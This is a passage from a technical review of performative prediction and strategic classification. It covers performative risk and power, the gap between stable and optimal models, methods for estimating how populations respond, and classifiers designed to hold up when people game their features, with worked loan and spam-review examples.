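Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two ways of lowering the loss. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of any new model θ is

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The first term is the loss of θ on the present population, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in loss from moving the population, and reducing it is steering. When the bank switches from the stable model to the optimal one, its loss on the present population rises by 0.0069, from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The resulting shift in the population then lowers the loss by 0.0111.

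An institution can steer people without meaning to. When the bank retrains from θ = 0.2 to 0.24, it expects from its existing data that its loss will fall by 0.0016. The loss actually falls by 0.0054, because the new model also makes borrowers more predictable. A bank that tracked only its loss would probably credit the whole improvement to better modelling.

Performative risk does not measure how steering affects the people steered. In the coin example, 70% of borrowers with a poor history default if the bank's predictions have no effect on them, and 76.7% default under the optimal model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) say in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the choice of loss function must balance accuracy against such side effects. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes an "appraisal" view, which sees performativity as potentially positive, from a "mitigation"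 view, which calls for counteracting it. Medicine shows why neither view fits every case. A hospital may predict an illness in order to prevent it, and each time it succeeds, a confident warning becomes a prediction error. Minimizing the squared error of such warnings could therefore favour a model that prompts less treatment.

The scope for steering depends on how far the institution can move people. Hardt and other colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2022, called performative power. Let z(u) be the present data of person u, and z_f(u) the data that person would have if the firm took action f. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

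P = the maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Suppose the bank uses θ = 0.25 and could switch to any θ between 0 and ½. Switching to either extreme would change default rates by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If no more borrowers switch between repaying and defaulting than that change requires, the bank's performative power P is 0.05. Steering can lower the bank's loss by at most P times L_z, where L_z is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

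Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without performative power to a price taker in economics, which must accept the market price. In a simple model of strategic users, a monopoly has the most power, personalized predictions increase a firm's power, and outside options reduce it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no power. An investigator does not need to know a platform's objective to measure its power. Performative power is defined as the largest effect any of the firm's actions could have, so the measured effect of one action, such as moving a product down a page of search results, is a lower bound on it.

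### How far a stable model can be from the optimum

The split into learning and steering also shows when a stable model is good enough. Let d be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. If the loss is γ-strongly convex, switching to the optimal model raises the loss on the present population by at least (γ/2)d². The data move by at most εd, so steering lowers the loss by at most L_zεd. The optimal model has no higher risk than the stable one, so the gain must cover the cost. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, or

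‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ,

where PO and PS stand for performatively optimal and performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved this bound, which holds for every stable model and every optimum. In the coin example L_z is at most 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

The bound is reassuring if feedback is weak, but L_z is often so large that the bound rules nothing out. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. Deploying θ produces a single data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, with θ between −1 and 1. The risk is then −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at θ = ±1. Because ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to θ = 0, with each round multiplying θ by 0.75.

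Suppose an institution starts at θ = 1, where its loss is −0.25. Refitting gives θ = 0.75, which has a loss of −0.28 on the current data but −0.14 after deployment. In every later round, the refitted model also has a lower loss than the old one on the current data and a higher loss once deployed. The distance bound in this example is 1.5, although no available model is more than 1 away from the stable one. Allowing a wider range of θ can make the gap in risk arbitrarily large.

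### When the performative risk is convex

An institution could instead try to go downhill on the performative risk itself. This works best if the risk is convex, so that it has no valleys other than the lowest one. But the risk can curve downwards even when the loss is strongly convex, as it does in the last example. With a single parameter and smooth functions, the second derivative shows why:

PR″(θ) = R_θθ + 2R_φθ + R_φφ, evaluated at φ = θ.

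R_θθ is the curvature of the loss on fixed data and is at least γ. R_φθ measures how the slope of the loss changes as the data move and can be as low as −εβ. R_φφ measures how the loss of a fixed model curves as the data move and can have either sign.

Miller and colleagues therefore add a condition called mixture dominance, which keeps R_φφ from being negative. For all models θ, θ′ and θ₀ and every α between 0 and 1, it requires

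R(αθ + (1 − α)θ′, θ₀) ≤ αR(θ, θ₀) + (1 − α)R(θ′, θ₀).

The data produced by a blend of two models must be no harder for θ₀ to predict than a mixture of the data the two models produce separately. The second derivative of the risk is then at least γ − 2εβ, so the risk is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β). The corresponding result holds for any number of parameters. This limit on ε is half the limit for retraining to converge. Between the two limits, retraining still converges but can end at the worst model. The coin example meets the condition exactly because default rates change linearly with θ, and the bound equals the risk's actual second derivative, 2 − 4ε.

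Some responses keep the risk convex however strong the feedback. In a location-scale family, deployment shifts and stretches a fixed distribution by amounts linear in θ. The simulated loan applicants, who all shift their features by −εθ, form such a family. Mixture dominance then holds whenever the loss is convex in the data, and R_φφ may be large enough to offset the feedback. For example, if outcomes are normal with mean εθ and variance 1, and the loss is ½(z − θ)², the risk is ½(1 − ε)²θ² plus a constant. This is convex for every ε, but retraining multiplies θ by ε each round, so it diverges once ε exceeds 1.

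The stable and optimal models can also differ when the forecast changes the spread of outcomes. Suppose the average outcome is 10 whatever the forecast, but the standard deviation equals the forecast. Retraining gives a forecast of 10, which is correct on average. The optimal forecast is 5, because lowering the forecast to 5 reduces the spread enough to halve the expected squared error, from 100 to 50.

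*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) replaces strong convexity with weaker conditions that need to hold only on the data the optimal model produces. But its main results assume that the optimal model is also stable. In the coin example, this is true only when there is no feedback.

### Estimating the response first

Even if the risk is convex, the institution cannot compute its slope, because the slope depends in part on how θ changes the data, which is unknown. It can estimate the slope by deploying slightly altered models and comparing their losses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, such methods need on the order of d²/Δ² records to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of parameters.

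Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for location families, in which z = z₀ + Mθ for some unknown matrix M. In the first stage, the institution deploys randomly chosen models and estimates M by regressing the data on the parameters. It also deploys θ = 0 repeatedly to collect records that no model has influenced. In the second stage, which requires no deployments, the institution adds the estimated shift for each candidate θ to the uninfluenced records, computes the loss, and picks the θ with the lowest loss. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the method requires on the order of d/Δ records. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 records instead of 1,000,000.

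The coin example is simple enough that the bank can find the optimal model from two deployments. If the default rate is 70% at θ = 0 and 74% at θ = 0.2, then μ and ε are both 0.2. The bank can then calculate that the optimal model is θ = ⅓ without having deployed it.

On the simulated bank, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand records, while the loss-comparing method had still not fully converged after a million. Both reached higher accuracy than the retraining methods even at ε = 0.0001. That gap is surprising for such weak feedback, since the distance bound shrinks in proportion to ε, but the retraining methods' slow convergence may partly explain it. At ε = 100, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining stopped improving after about 10,000 records, and the loss-comparing method did not reach useful accuracy. However, the simulator favours the two-stage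 method because its applicants shift exactly as the method assumes.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

Deploying random models on real borrowers does harm, because many of the models will be bad. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures this harm as performative regret, which is the amount by which each deployed model's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk, summed over all deployments. The paper assumes neither convexity nor a particular form of response, but the institution must know L_z and the sensitivity ε, or upper bounds on them.

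The problem resembles a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine played. An institution sees more than this. After deploying φ it has data from D(φ), on which it can compute the loss of any other model θ. The only thing it does not know is how the data would change if it deployed θ, and sensitivity limits that change. So

R(φ, θ) − L_zε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ R(φ, θ) + L_zε‖θ − φ‖.

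Suppose the bank in the coin example has deployed only θ = 0.2, with a loss of 0.194, and knows that ε = 0.2 and L_z = 1. On the data it has collected, θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25. Deploying θ = 0 would change that loss by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so its performative risk is at least 0.21, above 0.194, and it cannot be optimal. The same calculation excludes every θ below 0.08 or above 0.48. If the bank knew only that the loss at 0.2 was 0.194, it could not exclude any other θ, because the risk might be lower on either side of 0.2.

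The algorithm works in phases. It spreads trial models across the region that is still in play, deploys them one at a time, and drops any part of the region whose lowest possible risk exceeds the best risk it can already guarantee. In the next phase it halves the error it tolerates and places the trial models closer together. After T deployments the regret is, apart from logarithmic factors, of order

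√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

The dimension d is at most the number of parameters, and it is smaller if few models are close to optimal. If people do not respond to the model, only the √T term remains, which is 100 for 10,000 deployments. A standard bandit method would still have the power of T in the second term, which is about 4,600 for the same number of deployments and d = 10. The improvement comes from the fact that the institution already knows its own loss function and has to explore only how the population responds.

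With strong feedback and many parameters, the method is still very slow. The excess risk of its final model after T deployments shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many deployments when d = 10. Zhao objects that exploring the whole range of models is often infeasible. For location families, Jagadeesan and colleagues get regret of order √T by estimating the shift as they go.

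Assuming a form for the response may help even if that form is somewhat wrong. Lin and Zrnic (2023), as described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, split the excess risk of this approach into a part due to the wrong form, which more data doesn't remove, and a statistical part that shrinks like 1/√n with the number of records n. If data are scarce and the assumed form is roughly right, this approach can produce a better model than a method that assumes no form.

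### What one deployment cannot reveal

Estimating how people respond is a causal inference problem. Perdomo and colleagues note that D(θ) can be read as the result of an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. Data from one deployment show the result of only that intervention, but the institution wants to know the results of others.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when existing records can answer this. They assume that predictions affect outcomes but not features, and that a person responds only to the prediction received, whichever model made it. The quantity to learn is the average outcome of a person with features x if the institution were to issue the prediction ŷ:

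M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

The "do" means that the institution sets the prediction instead of observing which predictions go with which outcomes. If the institution knew M, it could evaluate any new model before deploying it.

Ordinary models make M impossible to identify because they always give the same prediction for the same features. This is why the 74% default rate in the coin example was not enough to tell how many defaults the bank's prediction had caused. A regression on two perfectly correlated variables has the same problem, and more records from the same model do not solve it.

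Randomizing the predictions solves the problem, as long as the old model could also have given each person any prediction the new model might give them. Some institutions already add random noise to predictions to protect privacy. A bank, however, would have to assign interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang say regulation currently prevents this.

An analyst can also identify the effect of a deterministic model's predictions if the model is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the average outcome is ax + bŷ, and the model predicts ŷ = x + x². The average outcome is then (a + b)x + bx², so the coefficient of x² gives b, the effect of the prediction. The analyst must know that the direct relation is a straight line. If it is curved, the analyst will mistake the curvature for an effect of the prediction.

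Cutoffs provide a third source of evidence. If a bank labels applicants as either high or low risk, those just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but receive different labels, so a jump in default rates at the cutoff must come from the label. The comparison gives little information about applicants far from the cutoff unless the effects of features and predictions are additive. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang advise using such estimates only for small updates to a model.

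They tested these ideas on census data with simulated responses. When any one of the three conditions held, adding the old prediction as an input produced models that still worked after a new model replaced the old one. When none held, adding it made the results worse. The method requires the institution to have stored its predictions, and Rodemann and colleagues say such records are usually unavailable.

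### Testing for feedback

An institution may first want to know whether its predictions have any effect. Ordinary drift detectors can show that data have changed, but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. The test divides the range of one feature into bands, gives alternate bands opposite predictions, and swaps the predictions after a set number of cases. If feedback is self-fulfilling, cases whose assigned prediction encourages them should become more common during each trial. A statistical test compares the changes for correct and incorrect predictions.

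In simulations where only one of two classes responded, the test detected strong feedback in 94% to 96% of runs, moderate feedback in 72%, and very weak feedback in 10%. Its false alarm rate in that experiment was also 10%. Across all experiments, false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 20%, which is high for a test with a nominal significance level of 1%, though Gower-Winter and colleagues consider it low. On a fraud data set in which only 0.172% of cases were positive, the test detected no feedback. Nobody has yet tried it on real feedback, because no suitable data set exists.

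Institutions that rely on routine monitoring may miss this feedback. A standard detector that watches for rising error missed it in every simulation, since self-fulfilling feedback can lower a model's error. The checkerboard test also became less sensitive when a real classifier handled some of the cases, because the classifier soon drove the population to a stable state where nothing was left to detect. The test therefore works best early on, and its drawback is that the institution must deliberately give some people wrong predictions.

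### Changing a population and learning from it

Most of these methods learn how people respond by making them respond. Rodemann and colleagues showed that this weakens what an institution can guarantee about people its model has not yet reached. In their German labour market records, 1,816 of the 60,147 residents who lost their jobs in 2012, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. For a model refitted to the changed data, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that its error on the original population exceeds its training error by no more than 0.3. This is a weak guarantee, because the error is logarithmic loss, on which a constant prediction of ½ scores 0.69. The 3% who changed account for 0.29 of the 0.3, and the limited sample size accounts for the rest.

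The guarantee can also weaken exponentially with the number of retraining rounds if people respond strongly enough. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the original model, fitted before anyone had reacted, and using the later data only to estimate how many people respond. Their bounds are worst-case limits, though, so the model with the best guarantee may not have the lowest loss. In the coin example, the original model, θ = 0.2, has a higher performative risk than both the stable model and the optimal one.

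## People who change their features to win a decision

An institution can measure how people respond to a model by deploying it, but this takes time and exposes people to bad models. Strategic classification instead derives the response from assumptions about what people want and how much money or effort it takes to change their features. If the assumptions are right, a designer can predict how people will respond to a classifier before deploying it.

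In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out the model that most later work uses. They open with the example of a school choosing pupils by the number of books in their household. This number correlates strongly with a child's success at school, but using it for admissions would give parents a reason to buy books that nobody reads. Some institutions keep their classifiers secret to prevent this. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Regulation also sometimes demands transparency. They therefore ask how accurate a classifier can be when everyone knows it.

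### The game

The two players are a designer, whom Hardt and colleagues call Jury, and the people being classified, whom they treat as a single player called Contestant. Each person has features x drawn from a distribution D, and h(x) is 1 if the person is qualified and −1 if not. Changing x to x′ costs c(x, x′). The game has two moves:

1. The designer publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible set of features the label 1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
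2. Each person sees f, changes x to some Δ(x), and receives the label f(Δ(x)).

The designer's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), so the designer wants the decision on the changed features to match the person's original status. The people's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)). In this game, changing features never makes anyone qualified, although in reality some changes do.

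In the full-information version, both players know the costs, the distribution and who is qualified. The strategic maximum is the highest accuracy the designer can reach in this version. In the more realistic version, the designer knows the cost function but has only a sample of labelled examples, collected before anyone had a reason to game the classifier. People still know the costs and the classifier f.

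Acceptance is worth 1 to a person and rejection −1, so going from rejected to accepted is worth 2. The best response for someone whom f already accepts is to stay put. Someone whom f rejects finds the accepted x′ that costs least to reach and moves there if the cost is less than 2. At a cost of exactly 2 the person is indifferent, and Hardt and colleagues assume that the person stays. The threshold is 2 only because the labels are ±1, and it sets the unit in which the model measures costs.

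### Setting the bar higher

Suppose x is a single score, spread evenly between 0 and 10. People whose original score is at least 5 are qualified. Raising the score by one unit costs 1, and being accepted is worth 2. A designer who ignores gaming accepts scores of 5 or more. Unqualified people who start between 3 and 5 can then reach 5 for less than 2, so the classifier accepts them too. They are 20% of the population.

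With a threshold of 7, only people whose original score is above 5 can reach it. The classifier's only mistake is to reject a qualified person with an original score of exactly 5, who would have to raise it by exactly 2. In general, a threshold of t accepts everyone whose original score is above t − 2.

The higher threshold works only because the qualified people between 5 and 7 move up to it at their own cost. The designer also has to know that cost. If a unit costs ½ instead of 1, people can move up to 4 units, and a threshold of 7 accepts everyone above 3, just as the naive threshold did. If a unit costs 2, people can move only 1 unit, and the classifier rejects the qualified people between 5 and 6.

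### Costs that reduce the problem to one score

Real classifiers use many features, and the designer could in principle accept any set of feature combinations. Hardt and colleagues found a class of costs for which this choice reduces to a single threshold. They call a cost function separable if

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)},

where c₁ depends only on where a person starts and c₂ only on where the person ends up. In the simplest case both are the same function g, the price of having a given set of features, and a move costs the difference in price. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Linear costs, in which each feature has a fixed price per unit, are also separable. A further condition, that every value of c₁ is also a value of c₂, ensures that everyone has some option that costs nothing.

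The argument for a single threshold runs as follows:

1. A person at x ends up accepted exactly when some accepted x′ costs less than 2, which means c₂(x′) < c₁(x) + 2.
2. Since the start and the destination enter the cost separately, the accepted x′ with the lowest c₂ is a cheapest destination for everyone. Let s be its value of c₂.
3. The people who end up accepted are therefore exactly those with c₁(x) > s − 2. Nothing else about f affects who gets in.
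4. The rule "accept if c₂(x′) ≥ s" has the same lowest value s, so it lets in the same people as f. The designer loses nothing by considering only rules of this form.
5. On m labelled examples, the number of mistakes changes only when s − 2 passes the c₁ of one of the examples. The designer can try at most m + 1 thresholds and keep the best.

The resulting algorithm comes within any chosen ε of the strategic maximum with high probability, and its running time and sample size are polynomial in 1/ε. This holds for any h, even one from a class that no efficient algorithm can learn in the ordinary setting. Gaming blurs the fine distinctions that make such classes hard to learn, so a designer who must allow for gaming could not use those distinctions.

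The strategic maximum may be low. If being qualified is unrelated to c₁, no threshold does better than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. The theorem's constants are also loose. Its guarantee of coming within 10 percentage points of the maximum with 95% confidence requires about 400,000 examples, even though the designer chooses only one number.

### Why other costs are harder

Ordinary distance is not separable. If the cost of moving from x to x′ is the distance between them, different people have different nearest accepted points, so the second step of the argument fails. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, but its running time grows exponentially with k. Any cost function on a finite set of feature combinations can be written in this form, though k may be as large as the square of the number of combinations.

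Hardt and colleagues prove that the designer's problem is NP-hard for general metric costs, which are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. Even with correct labels for the whole population X, computing the strategic maximum to within 1/|X|^η is NP-hard for any constant η > 0. The proof uses a metric in which every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so that for each person some moves are worth making to be accepted and others are not. Accepting a point therefore also lets in everyone for whom moving there is worthwhile. Choosing the accepted points that best let in qualified people and keep out unqualified ones can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The result covers only an error margin that shrinks as the population grows, so an efficient algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point could still exist.

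### Spam reviews

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for rating places. Half of the reviews were spam. They kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and assigned each a penalty for changing it. The penalty was high for gaining followers. It was also high for removing a link or a phone number, because the spam then loses its purpose. The penalty for adding words or capital letters was a tenth as large. The researchers describe these values as rather arbitrary.

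They then simulated the responses but gave the algorithm an inaccurate cost function, with random noise added to the coefficients and a squared-distance term in the true cost left out. Even so, the algorithm was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, once a small amount of gaming occurred. A hybrid that treated the standard classifier's score as another feature that is costly to change often did better still.

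In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) reproduced this set-up and compared it with their own method. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, nobody responds | 81% |
| Standard, people respond | about 54% |
| Hardt and colleagues, squared term near zero | about 69% |
| Hardt and colleagues, larger squared term | falls to 50% |
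| Levanon and Rosenfeld, squared term weighted 0.2 or more | about 80% |

Gaming removed almost all of the standard classifier's advantage over guessing. The older algorithm performed worse than its inventors reported. But the newer method used the true cost function and the older one could not, so the comparison reflects the value of knowing the cost function as well as the quality of the method.

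Mistakes in a classifier's weights are especially harmful under a linear cost, because a person can offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another. If the weights are not exactly proportional to the cost coefficients, some combination of changes raises the score at no net cost, and everybody can get accepted that way. The squared term in both experiments limits how far people can exploit this.

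### Anticipating the response or retraining on it

Perdomo and colleagues note that best response defines a distribution map. A sample from D(θ) is a person (x, y) drawn from the population as it was before any deployment, with x replaced by the best response to the model θ and the outcome y unchanged. Their simulation of loan applicants used this procedure with a quadratic cost.

Strategic classification is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the designer) commits to a move and a follower (the person being classified) then responds. The designer's best strategy, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, is the classifier with the lowest loss once people have responded to it, which is also the definition of a performatively optimal model. In the single-score example, if the loss is the share of wrong decisions, a threshold of t has a performative risk of |t − 7|/10, which is lowest at t = 7.

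Suppose instead that the designer doesn't anticipate anything and simply retrains, starting from a threshold of 5 and adjusting it in steps of half a point. After the first deployment, everyone who started between 3 and 5 has a score of exactly 5, and all of them are unqualified. On these data a threshold of 5.5 looks much better, because it rejects the whole group and wrongly rejects only the qualified people between 5 and 5.5. After each deployment, people respond again:

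| Deployed threshold | Who gets accepted | Wrong decisions | Best refit | Wrong decisions expected from refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 3 | 20% | 5.5 | 5% |
| 5.5 | Above 3.5 | 15% | 6 | 10% |
| 6 | Above 4 | 10% | None better than 6 | 10% |

Retraining stops at a threshold of 6. Half of the people gathered there are qualified, but the designer cannot tell which, so rejecting them all would not help. A designer who anticipates how people will respond sets the threshold at 7 and makes almost no mistakes.

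A threshold of 7 is also stable, but retraining could easily change it. Once people have responded to it, nobody has a score between 5 and 7, so every threshold in that range fits the data perfectly. A designer who refits the model might then happen to pick 5, the original threshold.

Perdomo and colleagues also bound how much worse retraining can do than anticipating people's responses. Under their conditions for convergence, retraining ends at a classifier whose performative risk exceeds that of the Stackelberg equilibrium by at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ and L_z limit how fast the loss changes with the parameters and the data, respectively. The threshold example does not meet these conditions, because counting wrong decisions gives a loss that is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

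### When the designer retrains faster than people adapt

In both cases so far, people respond to the classifier currently in use. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes sense only if the classifier stays in place long enough. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week. Most of a week's spam will then face a filter that has already adapted to it, so spammers should choose their emails with the retrained filter in mind, which makes them the leader and the provider the follower.

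This order can suit both sides. In one of their examples, the outcome is a feature x₀ plus noise, where x₀ has mean 0 and variance 1. People want high predictions and can raise their feature by up to 2. The designer predicts θx, where x is the feature after any change. If the designer leads, the best choice is θ = 0.2. People then raise their feature by 2, which raises their predictions by 0.4, and the designer's loss is 0.4 above the unavoidable noise.

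If people lead and raise their feature by m, the designer retrains to θ = 1/(1 + m²), so they gain m/(1 + m²). Their gain is largest at m = 1, because a bigger shift makes the designer discount the feature too heavily. People now gain 0.5, and the designer's excess loss falls to 0.25. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when people lead in a similar logistic regression model also, and in simulations both sides often did strictly better.

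As with the simulated bank, an intercept in the model could undo the shift, in which case nobody would gain from it. The result also requires people to act together. One person's data barely affects θ, so each person would do better to shift by 2 while everyone else shifts by 1. People do sometimes coordinate, and Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together to trigger surge pricing and return once fares have risen.

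### Learning from the features people choose to show

Hardt and colleagues assume that the designer knows the cost function and has data from before anyone gamed the system. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. People arrive one at a time, and the designer never sees each person's true features or individual costs. In each round, the designer deploys a linear classifier β, sees the features the person presents, and then learns the person's true label. In this model, only unqualified people, such as spammers, change their features.

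The designer needs to know the general shape of the costs. The cost must depend only on the change in features, be convex, and grow more than proportionally with the size of the change, as squared distance does. People in this model value a higher score rather than acceptance itself, so if cost were proportional to distance, a person facing a steep enough classifier would always gain by changing their features further.

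The designer's problem is convex under the restriction that only unqualified people move. For example, if the cost of moving is half the squared distance, an unqualified person moves from x to x + β, which raises their score from x·β to x·β + ‖β‖². The logistic loss on that person is log(1 + exp(x·β + ‖β‖²)), which is convex in β. The loss on qualified people is convex because they stay where they are, but it might not be convex if they moved too.

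The designer can therefore reduce the loss step by step by comparing the losses of slightly altered classifiers. Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret, the designer's total loss minus the total loss the best single classifier would have had, given how people would have responded to it. After n people with d features each, regret is of order √n if nobody is strategic and √d·n^(3/4) if a fixed share of them are. In the second case, halving the average regret per person takes 16 times as many people. The method also needs the true label of everyone it classifies, which a bank does not get for applicants it rejects.

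### How many examples gaming makes necessary

Learning theory measures the richness of a set of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed to learn grows in proportion to this dimension. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) defines a strategic version based on the labels people receive after they respond to the classifier. It also allows people to prefer different outcomes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people wanted to qualify for a test, while others without paid leave preferred to avoid one.

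For separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2, whatever set of classifiers the designer uses. For linear classifiers on d features, with a distance-like cost that is the same for everyone, it is at most d + 1. This equals their ordinary VC dimension, so gaming does not raise the bound. But if each person has their own distance-like cost, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite even with two features, in which case no number of examples guarantees learning.

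Even with enough examples and the same cost function for everyone, finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on those examples is NP-hard if preferences can vary freely. The problem can be solved efficiently if every unqualified person wants acceptance more than any qualified person does. The analysis assumes that the designer knows the cost function and how strongly each person in the training data wants to be accepted.

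An easy learning problem can become hard even if everyone can move only a short distance, as Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*. A small version of their construction has four classifiers on the number line. One accepts nothing, one accepts only the point 1.1, one only 2.01, and one only 1.11 and 2.11. No point is accepted by more than one classifier, so the VC dimension is 1. Now suppose two people, at 1⅓ and 2⅓, can each move by up to ⅓. The four classifiers then accept neither person, only the first, only the second, and both, which is every possible labelling. The same construction works for any number of people, and a more elaborate version gives a single set of classifiers with VC dimension 1 that becomes unlearnable whatever distance people can move.

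Such classifiers are contrived, since they encode information in the decimal places of the points they accept. Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning remains possible if formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the classifiers and the moves people can make. This condition covers common neural networks and the usual distance measures. The designer still has to know which moves people can make.

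### Training through the response

Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, which reached about 80% on the spam data, trains a classifier directly on the features people would present to it. This is difficult because a small change in the classifier usually has no effect on a person's best response and occasionally makes it jump, so the response provides no useful slope for training. The method therefore replaces the accept-or-reject decision with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that the response changes gradually. It solves for the response with a series of concave approximations, then uses an optimization solver that also computes how the solution changes with the classifier's weights.

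The method needs a known, convex cost function. The score must also be linear in the features people can change, or in learned representations of them, but a neural network can process everything else. In a test on firms in financial distress, each firm could alter only its latest figures, and a recurrent network processed its history. This network outperformed one trained without accounting for gaming by roughly 15 percentage points.

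If the designer has only an estimate of the cost of changing features, the method can train for the worst case over a range of costs around that estimate. In a synthetic test, the true cost was a quarter of the estimate, so people could change their features twice as much as the designer expected. Training on the estimate gave 74% accuracy and training for the worst case gave 91%, while knowing the true cost would have given nearly 100%.

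Another synthetic test shows that a wrong model of how people respond can be worse than no model. People could change their features only along a curve, but the designer assumed they could change them freely. The resulting classifier was right 52% of the time, compared with 89% for one that ignored gaming. When Levanon and Rosenfeld estimated the curve from data first, accuracy rose to 98%.

### Choosing the classifier at random

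In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study a designer who draws a classifier at random in each round. People see the drawn classifier before they respond. The designer must know the manipulation graph, which lists the changes each person could make, but does not need to know the exact costs of those changes.

Hiding the draw may hurt the designer, even though it might seem to make gaming harder. Hutton and colleagues cite earlier work by Ahmadi and others showing that a designer who hides the draw may suffer regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while revealing it makes slower growth possible. Hardt and colleagues had doubted secrecy for practical reasons, and this result adds a theoretical reason, at least when people already know the designer's odds.

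The designer normally sees only the features people present, but in some rounds can tell that these are their true features. People change their features only to win acceptance, so anyone the classifier rejects has not changed theirs. And if the classifier accepts everyone, nobody has a reason to change. In either case the designer can work out how every available classifier would have done on that person. The algorithm therefore accepts everyone in a small random share of rounds. In the other rounds it picks one of the available classifiers at random, favouring those that have done well so far.

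With n classifiers and T rounds, the algorithm's regret is of order √(T log n), which is the best possible rate even when nobody changes their features to win. The best previous bound was of order T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the new bound is about 260 mistakes and the old one about 2,000. The designer would accept everyone in about 2.6% of rounds, which a lender might find expensive, though the regret bound already counts the resulting mistakes. Hutton and colleagues prove that a designer limited to the n original classifiers cannot always achieve this rate.

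When one of the classifiers would make no mistakes, randomization helps only for a limited time. In Hutton and colleagues' hardest case, each classifier accepts a single point, and an unqualified person can reach all of these points except one. A designer restricted to these classifiers has to find the one whose point this person can't reach, and each mistake rules out only one candidate. Hutton and colleagues prove that using other classifiers doesn't avoid the problem in the long run. Earlier work by Shao and others showed that if the manipulation graph is unknown, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of classifiers.

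These methods treat the cost of gaming as fixed while the classifier is in use. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers costs that depend on the classifier's past decisions in ways the designer cannot fully predict. For example, lax oversight can make later gaming easier. How people respond then depends on earlier classifiers as well as the current one.

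## Gaming and genuine improvement

In the original game of strategic classification, changing features never makes an unqualified person qualified. This assumption fits spam, since a spammer who rewords a review is still a spammer, but it fits Hardt and colleagues' school admissions example less well. Buying unread books does not help a pupil learn, but if the school selected pupils by hours of study, some would study more and would probably learn more.

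Study hours and books at home may both predict a pupil's success well in past records. Study hours affect what a pupil learns, but books may be correlated with success only because supportive homes tend to produce both. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) calls features like study hours causal and features like books correlative. A designer who accounts for this difference has to anticipate how people will change their features and how those changes will affect their outcomes.

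### Defining improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat a person's response as an intervention that sets some features to new values. They then ask what outcome the same person would have had with those values. The improvement due to a classifier f is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before].

If I(f) is positive, f encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

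Past records often cannot show whether a classifier will encourage gaming or genuine improvement. Suppose a software company favours applicants who have contributed to many open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled programmers may simply contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same records, but rewarding contributions produces better programmers only if contributing builds skill.

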